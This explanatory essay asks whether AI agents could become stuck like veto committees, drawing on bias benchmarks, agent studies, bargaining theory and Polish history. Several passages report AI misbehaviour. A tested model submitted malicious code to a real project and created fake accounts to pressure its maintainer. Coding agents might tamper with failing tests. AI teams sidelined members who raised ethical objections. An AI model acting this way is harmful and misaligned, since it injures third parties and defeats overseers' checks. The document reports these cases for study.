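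Researchers have measured omission bias far more carefully than status-quo bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) introduced 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and reported results for 20 models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 pairs of questions from that collection, 100 for each bias, including status-quo bias. Each pair asks the same question with and without a detail meant to trigger the bias, and the model answers on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

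Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the models' answers shifted by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. About a fifth of the answers moved by more than one step. These figures combine 30 biases, however, so they are very weak evidence about the 100 pairs on status-quo bias. Huang and colleagues also group status-quo bias with omission bias, although Ritov and Baron's experiments gave good reason to separate them.

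Huang and colleagues tried to remove bias by telling models to think carefully and rely on the facts, but this reduced accuracy on this group of 30 biases by 4.4 points overall. They had more success with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is working out an answer. Steering cut biased answers by 26% to 32% across the four groups of biases they studied. Llama's general abilities barely suffered, but Qwen lost up to 19 points on other benchmarks when they steered it away from this group of biases.

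### Drives that inhibit one another

Shard theory, an account of how learning gives rise to values, describes the most likely way for training to produce something like a veto committee. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They start from the claim that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, mainly in similar situations, rather than installing a goal in the learner. After many rewards in many situations, the learner has a collection of these computations, called shards, each of which influences decisions when the situation activates it.

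Suppose developers reward the water AI for cutting household bills when it works on the accounts and for protecting fish when it works on river surveys. It might then develop one shard concerned with bills and another concerned with the river. When the AI considers a dam, the bill shard makes it more likely to go ahead and the river shard makes it less likely. If each shard can suppress plans that the other promotes, the AI may end up doing nothing.

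This would be inertia rather than any of the other three things called status-quo bias, because the AI would still carry out any plan that both shards favoured. But shard theory explains only why an AI would have several standards, not why each would have a veto.

A shard's influence is closer to a weight than to a veto. The dam's scores in the opening example add up to 4.4, so an AI that acts on any total above zero builds the dam. If the AI needs a total above 5, it leaves the river alone, but it is then a maximiser with a bonus for leaving things as they are, and it will build a slightly better dam whose total exceeds 5. The river shard has a veto only if its opposition can outweigh any amount of support.

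A shard can veto a plan only if something activates it. If the AI sees the dam as a row of construction costs in a spreadsheet, with no mention of the river, the river shard may stay inactive and the plan may pass. Human committees have this problem too, but their members can at least ask what is missing from the spreadsheet.

### Attachment to earlier steps

A language model's next action depends on a record of what has happened so far, including its own earlier actions. It might therefore become attached to its own plans, sticking to them because the record shows that it chose them.

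Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested for this in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. They call the trait "inertia bias", although it has little to do with the inertia of a veto committee. In their test, an agent sees the results of a web search and can either open a page or search again. In 245 cases, three human annotators agreed that the results were irrelevant, so the agent should search again. In another 209, they agreed that at least one result looked relevant, so the agent should open a page.

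Zhang and colleagues presented every case in two ways, once with a record showing the search as the agent's own action and once with the same results given as information from outside. The table shows how often each model correctly rejected irrelevant results.

| Model | Own search (%) | Outside information (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 31.4 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
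| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.1 | 87.4 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1 | 41.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 81.6 | 13.9 |

When a model was right under one presentation and wrong under the other, 91.9% of the errors came when the search was its own. Simple features of the results, such as their number or length, did not predict which cases would change. On the 209 cases where opening a page was correct, the models did better when the search was their own. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 97.6% with its own search and 85.7% otherwise. So the models became more willing to carry on, which helped when carrying on was right, but did not become worse at judging relevance in general.

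"Attachment" may be too strong a word for this. Qwen3-max wrote the search queries for the test, so the other five models were apparently sticking to queries they had never written. Qwen3-max showed the second-smallest difference. The models may instead have learned that an agent that has just run a search usually opens a page next. It would be useful to compare these results with a test in which the record shows another agent running the search.

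Whatever its cause, the tendency can lead an agent to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand how an agent built on GPT-4.1 handled GAIA, a set of difficult research questions. In 24.0% of its searches, the agent failed to recognise unhelpful results and followed a wrong path, which led to wrong answers on 13.5% of the subtasks it had divided the questions into. They don't claim that every kind of agent does this, and they leave coding and planning agents for later research.

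### The pressure to finish tasks

Developers also reward agents for getting things done, which counteracts all these routes to inertia. Suppose each of three standards independently blocks a fifth of an AI's plans. About 51% of plans get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one standard stops blocking plans, 64% do. When training rewards only finished tasks, any adjustment that weakens a standard will therefore tend to earn more reward, and training will reinforce that adjustment.

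Zhang and colleagues showed that training can target this kind of habit directly. They trained a small model on examples of the right next step, then rewarded it mainly for choosing that step after a search of its own. The finished model rejected irrelevant results 66.9% of the time when the search was its own and 68.6% when it was not, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. If the original model had a gap like those in the table, training removed nearly all of it.

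Training rewards can include something like vetoes. Developers often train coding agents on tasks where a change to a program succeeds only if it fixes a fault and passes every existing test. Each test acts as a veto, and the agent learns to look for changes that satisfy them all. But the agent also earns no reward for leaving the program alone. When no acceptable change is available, a committee whose members hold vetoes keeps the status quo, while an agent trained this way has a reason to keep trying things, which might include tampering with a failing test.

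Rewarding an AI for completing tasks does not discourage a veto that never blocks those tasks. An AI trained on office work could keep a strong objection to damaging rivers, because the work gives it no occasion to act on that objection. Training is most likely to remove vetoes that interfere with the work developers want, and the vetoes that survive may be ones nobody has tested.

One incident shows how little some current agents hold back. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off. According to the institute's October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.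 The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked no less often. When the institute asked it separately about attacking, the model often said that doing so would be harmful, so recognising the harm did not act as a veto.

This single incident, which happened under unusual conditions, cannot show that all AI systems lack inertia. It does show that at least one capable agent trained today will act even when doing so violates one of its standards. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain their restraint.

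### Whether models rank everything

An AI can behave like a veto committee only if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found signs that models leave fewer pairs unranked as they grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", and repeated each question with the order reversed.

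Larger models chose more decisively and more often made the same choice when the order or wording changed. Circular preferences also became rarer, with a probability below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the growing decisiveness as a form of completeness, but say decisiveness alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent or random.

They also checked whether a utility function could describe the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

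P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the average for *x* rises further above the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

In principle, a preferential gap could show up as a poor fit between this formula and a model's choices. Suppose a model splits its choices evenly between the dam and today's arrangement, and also between a slightly cheaper dam and today's arrangement. The formula then gives all three options the same average, so it predicts an even split between the two dams. If the model always picks the cheaper dam, the formula does not fit its choices. But a test needs many pairs like the two dams to detect this, and a varied list of outcomes is not designed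 to include them.

A more basic problem is that the models in this experiment had no status quo. They had to choose between two states, and neither was their current one. On Masatlioglu and Ok's account, a veto committee in that position picks the option with the highest total score, so its preferences would look complete. Its vetoes would show only if one of the options were its current state. The results from *Utility Engineering* are therefore evidence that large models can rank outcomes when they have to, but they do not show whether the same models would refuse to move from one outcome to another.

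Later work shows how much the choice of answers can matter. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models incomplete information about someone's preferences and asked questions that the information could not settle. For example, a model might be told how a person ranks single items and then be asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. If one bundle contains the person's favourite item and the other contains more items, the ranking may not determine the answer.

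All four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" as an answer option, the models more often recognised questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. But on a related task that asked whether a person preferred one item to another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to choose that option when the question had a definite answer.

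These were gaps in what the models knew about someone else, so the experiment does not measure the models' own preferences. It still matters for inertia, because the models tended to fill the gaps with a rule of their own, and an AI that does this may act where it would otherwise leave things as they are. For example, if residents cannot rank a cheaper water supply against a healthier river, an AI acting for them could leave the two unranked and the river alone, or it could apply its own rule and build the dam.

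### Why inconsistency is not deadlock

A model may give different answers when someone asks it the same question several times. It is tempting to see this as a sign of conflicting values that might hold an AI back. Alexander Hägele, Aryo Gema and colleagues (2026) studied such inconsistency in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the error that comes from differences between runs. They define incoherence as the share of the total that comes from variance:

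incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues found that this share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, argued that the measure is easy to misread. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a high score does not mean that the model is erratic in absolute terms. The score can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

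A deadlocked committee would have an incoherence of zero. Suppose the right answer is to build a dam, and one member always vetoes it. The committee gives the same wrong answer every time, so all of its error is bias, and the river stays protected however often someone asks. An erratic AI with a 10% chance of approving the dam each time it is asked has about an 88% chance of approving it at least once in twenty requests (1 − 0.9²⁰). Because a dam is hard to remove, one approval is enough to end the protection that earlier refusals gave the river.

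Random answers can also look like omission bias in the tests described above. A model that picked action or inaction at random, with equal odds, would choose inaction in both versions of a scenario 25% of the time and action in both equally often, so the two columns have to be read together. GPT-4o-mini chose inaction in both versions 45.0% of the time and action in both only 2.3% of the time, a gap that random answers would not produce. GPT-4o's figures of 6.0% and 8.7% show no lean towards inaction.

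### From answers about stories to preferences about the world

Most of these tests measure what models recommend to characters in stories. The deer, trolley and roommate scenarios each have a status quo, but it exists only in the story, and the model's answer changes nothing in its own surroundings. The UK institute's replays suggest that such answers can be a poor guide to what a model does, since the model described an attack as harmful in one setting and carried it out in another. The research-agent test is closer to a test of action, but it measures only the next step in a search, and opening an irrelevant page changes little in the world.

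A test of inertia would need an agent with something lasting to manage. The agent could run a simulated water network for several months, with one score for cost and another for the river. Testers could then make the small offers described earlier, such as a slight improvement on both scores followed by a swap that helps one and hurts the other. They would have to repeat each offer many times to tell whether refusals were due to chance, and make sure that refusing did not always mean answering "no".

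Changing the set-up would help distinguish inertia from the other kinds of status-quo bias. If a change that is worse by both standards will go ahead unless the agent cancels it, an agent with strong omission bias will let it happen, but a veto committee will cancel it. An agent that values the present network for its own sake will reject some improvements that a committee would accept. If some agents design the network while others inherit an identical one, attachment to earlier plans should appear mainly in the designers.

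None of the studies described here did this, so the evidence for inertia in present models is indirect. Even an agent that passed would have shown only its preferences over the states in the simulation. An AI might refuse every harmful swap between cheap water and a healthy river and still not object to draining a wetland that neither score measured.

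## Why human committees deadlock and whether an AI would

Nobody has yet tested models directly for inertia, so much of the case for expecting it rests on an analogy with parliaments, boards and councils. The strength of that analogy depends on why those bodies get stuck. Some deadlocks come from what the members want, and others from the difficulty separate people have in dealing with each other. The subagents in a single AI might avoid much of that difficulty, since they might hold the same beliefs, share a memory, search through plans quickly and bind themselves to agreements easily.

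### Members who want different things

The political scientist George Tsebelis compared political systems by how easily they can change policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis later expanded the theory in the book *Veto Players*, which argues, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press, that policy becomes more stable when there are more veto players or when their ideologies are further apart.

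One member with distant preferences can limit what a committee agrees on more than several members with similar ones. Suppose a committee's members must all agree to change the level of a reservoir, which now stands at 5 metres, and each prefers levels closer to their own ideal. A member whose ideal is 6 metres will accept anything between 5 and 7, and one whose ideal is 8 will accept anything between 5 and 11, so the two can agree on any level between 5 and 7. Adding a third member with an ideal of 7 makes no difference, because that member accepts everything the other two could agree on. But if the third member's ideal is 4, they accept only levels between 3 and 5, and the committee is deadlocked at 5.

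This cause of deadlock would apply fully to subagents. With a shared memory, they could know exactly how much their standards differed, but knowing this would not reduce the difference. We don't know how much an AI's standards would differ from one another. They would all come from the same training, which might make them more alike than those of rival political parties. But developers often reward a model for things that conflict, such as being helpful and being cautious.

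### Too few proposals

A committee that can only raise or lower a reservoir has very few options. But most real plans have many parts, and a committee may be deadlocked only because nobody has suggested the right combination.

If ten committee members each independently have a 50% chance of vetoing a fixed proposal, it passes only about once in a thousand times.

Now suppose a planner can design the proposal by making small adjustments, up or down, to several things, such as the price of water, the reservoir's level and the river's summer flow. Each member's interests can be drawn as an arrow pointing towards the change that would help it most. The member gains from any small change that points less than 90 degrees away from its arrow. With two things to adjust, some change benefits everyone if and only if all the arrows lie on the same side of some line through the starting point. With three,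 the line becomes a plane.

Wendel's theorem, a result in geometry from 1962, gives the probability of this when the arrows point in random directions. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof of it. For *n* members and *d* independent things to adjust, the probability that some change suits everyone is:

P = [C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *d*−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

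C(*n*−1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*−1. With ten members and three things to adjust, the sum is 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and the probability is 46/512, or 9%.

| Independent things to adjust | Chance that some change suits all ten members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 10 or more | 100% |

Kabluchko and Tarasov state the theorem for cases with more members than things to adjust. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) also covers the last row, where the sum includes every possible term and the probability is 100%.

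The theorem assumes that each member is as likely to want a change as to want its opposite, whatever the others want. It also assumes that the arrows are in general position, meaning that in any group of up to *d* arrows, none is a combination of the others. Applying the theorem to a committee further assumes that the planner can adjust everything in both directions.

Real committees may break these assumptions in ways that help or hurt. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) describes Wagner and Welzl's result that Wendel's figure is the lowest possible if the members' arrows are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. So a general tendency to want similar things can only help. But if two members have exactly opposite interests, no change can suit both, however many things the planner can adjust. Even a thousand valves help little if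 they all just trade lower bills against a healthier river.

In large committees, the switch from deadlock to agreement is abrupt. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that it happens when there are about two members for each thing to adjust. With 100 members, the chance that some change suits everyone is below 0.01% with 30 things to adjust and above 99.99% with 70. If an AI has only a handful of standards and can adjust hundreds of things that affect them differently, it should nearly always find a change that is better by every standard.

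However, this applies only to a starting point that nobody has already improved. As the planner makes changes that suit everyone, fewer such changes remain, until the arrows no longer fit on one side of any line or plane. A good planner is therefore deadlocked only where no Pareto improvement remains, and it might change a great deal before getting there. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gains would be, so some could be too small to notice.

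Even when a plan would suit everyone, somebody has to propose it. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the language model Qwen3-Next-80B play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, each group received a fallback payoff.

In one game, the fallback gave the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan giving them 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one giving them 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second voted against it, so everyone got the fallback. Over 60 games, the representative making the request always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but only six games ended with such a plan. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to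 31.

Across both versions of the games, the representatives approved all 37 proposals that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. The deadlock came from the proposer, which kept asking for too much and ended up with less. Two of the four plans in each game would have benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one about half the time, more often than this one did.

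An AI could have the same problem if it used one of its standards to generate plans and the others only to reject them. In the water case, it might propose one cheap dam after another to meet the cost standard and reject them all under the river standard, without ever considering repairing the pipes. Fast search would help only if the AI searched for plans that satisfied every standard. Nobody knows whether training would produce an AI that searches this way.

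### No way to pay the losers

A plan that harms one member may still pass if the members who gain can compensate the one who loses. The Coase theorem holds that a group will always reach the efficient outcome this way if bargaining costs nothing. Governments often can't make such payments, or can't make them without distorting the economy.

Subagents have no money to give each other, so an AI would have to add the compensation to the plan. In the opening example, the dam scored +3.2 on cost, +4.6 on drought and −3.4 on the river. Suppose the AI could also restore wetlands and release more water in summer, which would lower the cost and drought scores by 1 and 1.5 and raise the river score by 4. The package would score +2.2, +3.1 and +0.6, and every subagent would approve it. An AI that plans quickly could check thousands of such packages, whereas a city council might consider three or four.

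This works only if the objecting member accepts substitutes. If the river standard measures the overall health of rivers, restoring another stretch might satisfy it. If it forbids damming this particular river, nothing the planner adds will help. We don't know which kind of standard training produces, and the same AI could have both.

### Private information and bluffing

People who bargain usually know their own interests better than anyone else, and they can gain by misrepresenting them. When a buyer and a seller both pretend to be reluctant, a deal that would have suited both can fall through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully prevent this. Their proof assumes that each side knows only its own valuation, that the two valuations are independent and could fall in overlapping ranges, that either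 side can refuse to take part, and that no outsider subsidises the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a seller and a buyer each value a used pump at somewhere between £0 and £100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium their paper describes, a seller who values the pump at £50 asks for £58.33, and a buyer who values it at £70 offers £55. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at £60.

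Trade happens in this game only when the buyer values the pump at least £25 more than the seller does. About 44% of worthwhile trades therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gains on average. No other bargaining rules do better under the same conditions.

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when everyone must approve a yes-or-no decision, and each member's valuation is private and independent of the others, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. The paper gives an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that the change is worthwhile.

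If an AI's planner can read every subagent's scores directly, bluffing is impossible and this cause of deadlock disappears. Even partial openness might help. The textbook entry *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* mentions later work showing that the theorem's result depends on how information is distributed, and that it can fail when the parties trade a variable quantity instead of a single object. Subagents trained on the same data would probably have related valuations, and many plans, such as building a dam, can vary in size.

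But a trained network might not have access to its own standards in this way. A standard might only produce a reaction to a specific plan, so the planner would have to estimate the reactions to other plans. Training could also exaggerate these reactions. If stronger reactions made a standard more likely to determine the action, and the resulting actions earned more reward, training would strengthen the reactions further. The effect would resemble bluffing, although no part of the system would be trying to deceive. Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

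### Promises that nobody can enforce

Compensation for a change often comes after the change itself. Suppose the river member would approve the dam this year in return for wetlands in three years. Once the dam is built, the cost member gains nothing by paying for the wetlands and can veto them. If the river member foresees this, it vetoes the dam. Human committees use contracts and courts to make such promises binding, but a parliament can usually repeal what an earlier parliament promised.

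An AI has some simple remedies, such as restoring the wetlands first or writing both projects into one program that it could not stop halfway. The argument that members gain by making contracts with each other relies on such commitments being easy to make.

Being able to commit easily could also cause deadlock. Suppose a project will produce a surplus of 10, and two members can each commit to rejecting any plan that gives them less than 6. If both do so, no plan can pass, even though each knows what the other would gain. A central planner that made commitments for everyone would avoid this, but subagents that made their own might not. A promise also lasts only as long as the system that made it. If developers retrained the AI after it built the dam, the new version might have no reason to restore the wetlands.

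### Not knowing who will gain

People may reject a change that would benefit most of them because they don't know who the winners will be. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives a numerical example, adapted here to 100 workers deciding on a trade reform by majority vote.

Forty of the workers are in an industry that will certainly benefit, and each will gain 0.2. The other 60 are in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of these will move to better jobs and gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 will lose 0.2 each. So 60 workers will gain and 40 will lose, for a net gain of 4. If everyone knew who the winners were, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

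But the 60 workers in the shrinking industry don't know which of them will be lucky. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, so each expects to lose about 0.067:

(1/3) × 0.2 − (2/3) × 0.2 ≈ −0.067

All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why business groups in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey were unenthusiastic about trade reforms but later became their strongest defenders.

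Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that will harm most of them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 30 workers will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but only ten of the winners know who they are. The other 90 each expect a gain of 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik nevertheless find a bias towards the status quo, because voters can repeal a reform that turns out badly but never learn what a rejected reform would have done.

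The argument changes when every member has a veto. In the first example, 40 workers lose, so the committee would reject the reform even if everyone knew who would lose. In the second, all 100 expect to gain, so the committee would approve the reform, although 70 would veto it if they knew the results. Similarly, in Lederman's coin toss, members who vote on averages accept a gamble but would refuse each of its outcomes. Uncertainty about who will gain is therefore a poor reason to expect deadlock in an AI whose standards all have vetoes, and it can even lead the AI to approve a change that would otherwise be vetoed.

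Uncertainty about the size of a plan's effects could still block it, if the forecast showed a loss by one standard that would not in fact occur. This could happen even if all the members held the same beliefs, because their shared forecast could be wrong. An AI could learn more about proposals it would otherwise reject by running simulations or trying them in one district. How much it learned would depend on how accurate the simulations were and how closely the district resembled the rest of the city.

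### Poland's liberum veto

The best-known case of deadlock by veto is the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the Sejm. Under a rule called the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed. A deputy set the precedent in 1652 by refusing to let a session run past its time limit. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before it had finished its business, and in 1688 a session collapsed before it had begun. Of the about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto.

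Conservative nobles used the veto to block constitutional change, and foreign governments bribed deputies to use it. Between 1697 and 1763, Russia sponsored 11 vetoes, while Prussia and France sponsored seven each. The central government could not raise enough money or make effective laws, and power passed to regional assemblies and rich landowners. Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the country in 1772. A constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but further partitions in 1793 and 1795 ended the state's existence.

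Many historians think the veto was a major cause of this collapse. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while much of Europe was fighting over religion. Both views may be right, since a rule that stops a majority from persecuting a minority can also stop the country from raising an army.

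The Polish case shows a cause of deadlock that faster search and better communication would not remove. Anyone who wanted to paralyse the Sejm needed to bribe only one deputy. If each of an AI's standards could veto a plan, someone could paralyse the AI by triggering just one of them, perhaps with false reports that every plan would poison the river. A shared memory might make this easier, because a false report would reach every member at once. The case also shows a danger in bundling. Packages help to compensate losers, but all the laws of a Sejm session stood or fell together, so one objection could destroy unrelated agreements.

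### Groups of AI agents

In experiments, groups of language models often fail to agree even when their members share a goal. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a single number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, but only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Most of the failed runs ran out of time.

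The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Even with no saboteurs present, telling the agents that there might be some cut the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Other work also points to problems of procedure. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), agents can fail to agree even when there are few enough saboteurs for a known algorithm to guarantee agreement. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents often revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round may not last into the next.

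In Ali's games, good plans rarely reached a vote, but groups can also fail after someone proposes a workable deal. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes negotiations among six parties, some of which held vetoes. Someone proposed a valid deal in 97% of runs, but all six parties agreed in only 37%. A method for estimating the other parties' preferences raised the agreement rate to as much as 62%, which suggests that private information caused some of the failures.

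In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) asked 36 agents with conflicting interests to agree on red or blue. An agent earned 20p if the group chose its favourite colour, 15p if the group chose the other one and nothing if the group failed to agree. Either colour was therefore better for every agent than no agreement. Groups built from six open models agreed in only 7.6% of games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 71%, though not in all the same conditions. People in similar experiments had agreed between 18% and 95% of the time.

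ChatGPT 5.6-sol was less likely than the open models to choose a different colour from most of its neighbours. But in a network of nine tight clusters, it failed all 30 games when agents could not send messages, and succeeded in 18 when neighbours could message each other. The condition closest to a shared memory let every agent message the whole network. With this setup, Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 games and Mistral Large in 28, but three other open models never agreed, so better communication does not always end a deadlock.

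Some groups of AI agents do converge. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents discussing topics such as bitcoin moved towards a common opinion, and they moved closer still when told how much weight to give their own views. However, they were exchanging opinions and did not have to approve a binding change.

Groups can also be less restrained than their members. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks in which profit or another business goal conflicted with ethics. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank asked for ways to make more money from loans. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes.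 A team using the same model proposed offering loans with automatic refinancing to people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Some team members raised ethical concerns, but they had no veto, and others ignored their emails or left the objectors out of later conversations. In the software tasks, the teams divided up the work and nobody kept track of the ethical goal. The difference was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, so working in teams does not inevitably cause it.

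These experiments are weak evidence about what happens inside a single model. The agents had separate memories and communicated through messages, often with a deadline, whereas subagents in one network might share the same picture of the world and have no need to send messages. Researchers also chose the voting rules and, in many of the experiments, the agents' goals. It is unknown whether training a single AI would produce conflicting standards with vetoes at all. Each agent was also a complete model that could plan and argue, while a subagent might be no more than a tendency to reject certain plans.

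The experiments found effects in opposite directions. Ali's representatives missed plans that all of them would have approved, while Anthropic's teams went ahead with plans that a single agent had refused to make.

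## Whether a capable agent would keep its vetoes

Even if training produced an AI whose standards each held a veto, the AI might get rid of the vetoes once it could look ahead and see what it loses by keeping them. Wentworth, who had proposed the veto committee as a model of agents, came to think that it would after considering an argument from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* explains the argument with an example in which John and David, who wrote the paper, have to share a pizza.

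### What the members gain from a contract

John and David score three of the toppings like this.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both agree. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

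A small example shows what they lose this way. They start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability. They then get two offers in turn, each equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If they start with anchovy, they keep it, because David rejects pepperoni. If they start with mushroom, they end up with pepperoni unless both offers are anchovy. The final pizza is therefore mushroom with probability 1/8, anchovy with probability 1/2 and pepperoni with probability 3/8.

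Before the game starts, they could sign a contract. John promises never to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy. In return, they toss a coin once, and if it lands heads, David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni for the whole game. Otherwise he keeps it.

| Start | Offers | Probability | With vetoes | Contract, heads | Contract, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy, then anchovy | 1/8 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Anchovy |
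| Mushroom | Anchovy, then pepperoni | 1/8 | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni, then either | 1/4 | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy, then anchovy | 1/8 | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | At least one pepperoni | 3/8 | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy |

Averaged over heads and tails, the contract cuts the chance of mushroom from 1/8 to 0, raises the chance of pepperoni from 3/8 to 1/2, and leaves the chance of anchovy at 1/2. Both average scores rise by 0.125, John's from 1.875 to 2 and David's from 2.375 to 2.5.

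The contract needs the coin toss. If David always gave way, David's average would fall to 2.25, which is worse than with vetoes, and if David never did, John's would fall to 1.5. Whichever way the coin lands, one of them will regret the contract and want the old veto back, so the contract works only if it is binding.

### From one contract to a maximiser

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example. They call preferences strongly incomplete when there are three states A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. This is a preferential gap, with B as the slightly improved version of A.

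Such a system can always do better by adding preferences at random. It adopts a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Suppose both start at 1. If C is now rarer than it was under the vetoes, the system lowers the second probability until C is as common as before. If C is now more common, it lowers the first instead. Because C's frequency changes smoothly, some setting must restore it exactly. The only change is that some of A's probability has moved to B. In the pizza example, setting both probabilities to 1 cuts the chance of anchovy to 1/4, and lowering David's probability to 1/2 restores it.

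If a system has no such trio of states, the remaining gaps in its preferences behave like ties. It can sort its states into groups with no preferences inside them, and the groups then fall into a single order. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function, so the system is already a maximiser. A system with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system which avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility, unless bargaining breaks down. They offer this as an intuitive argument and hope that somebody else will make it rigorous.

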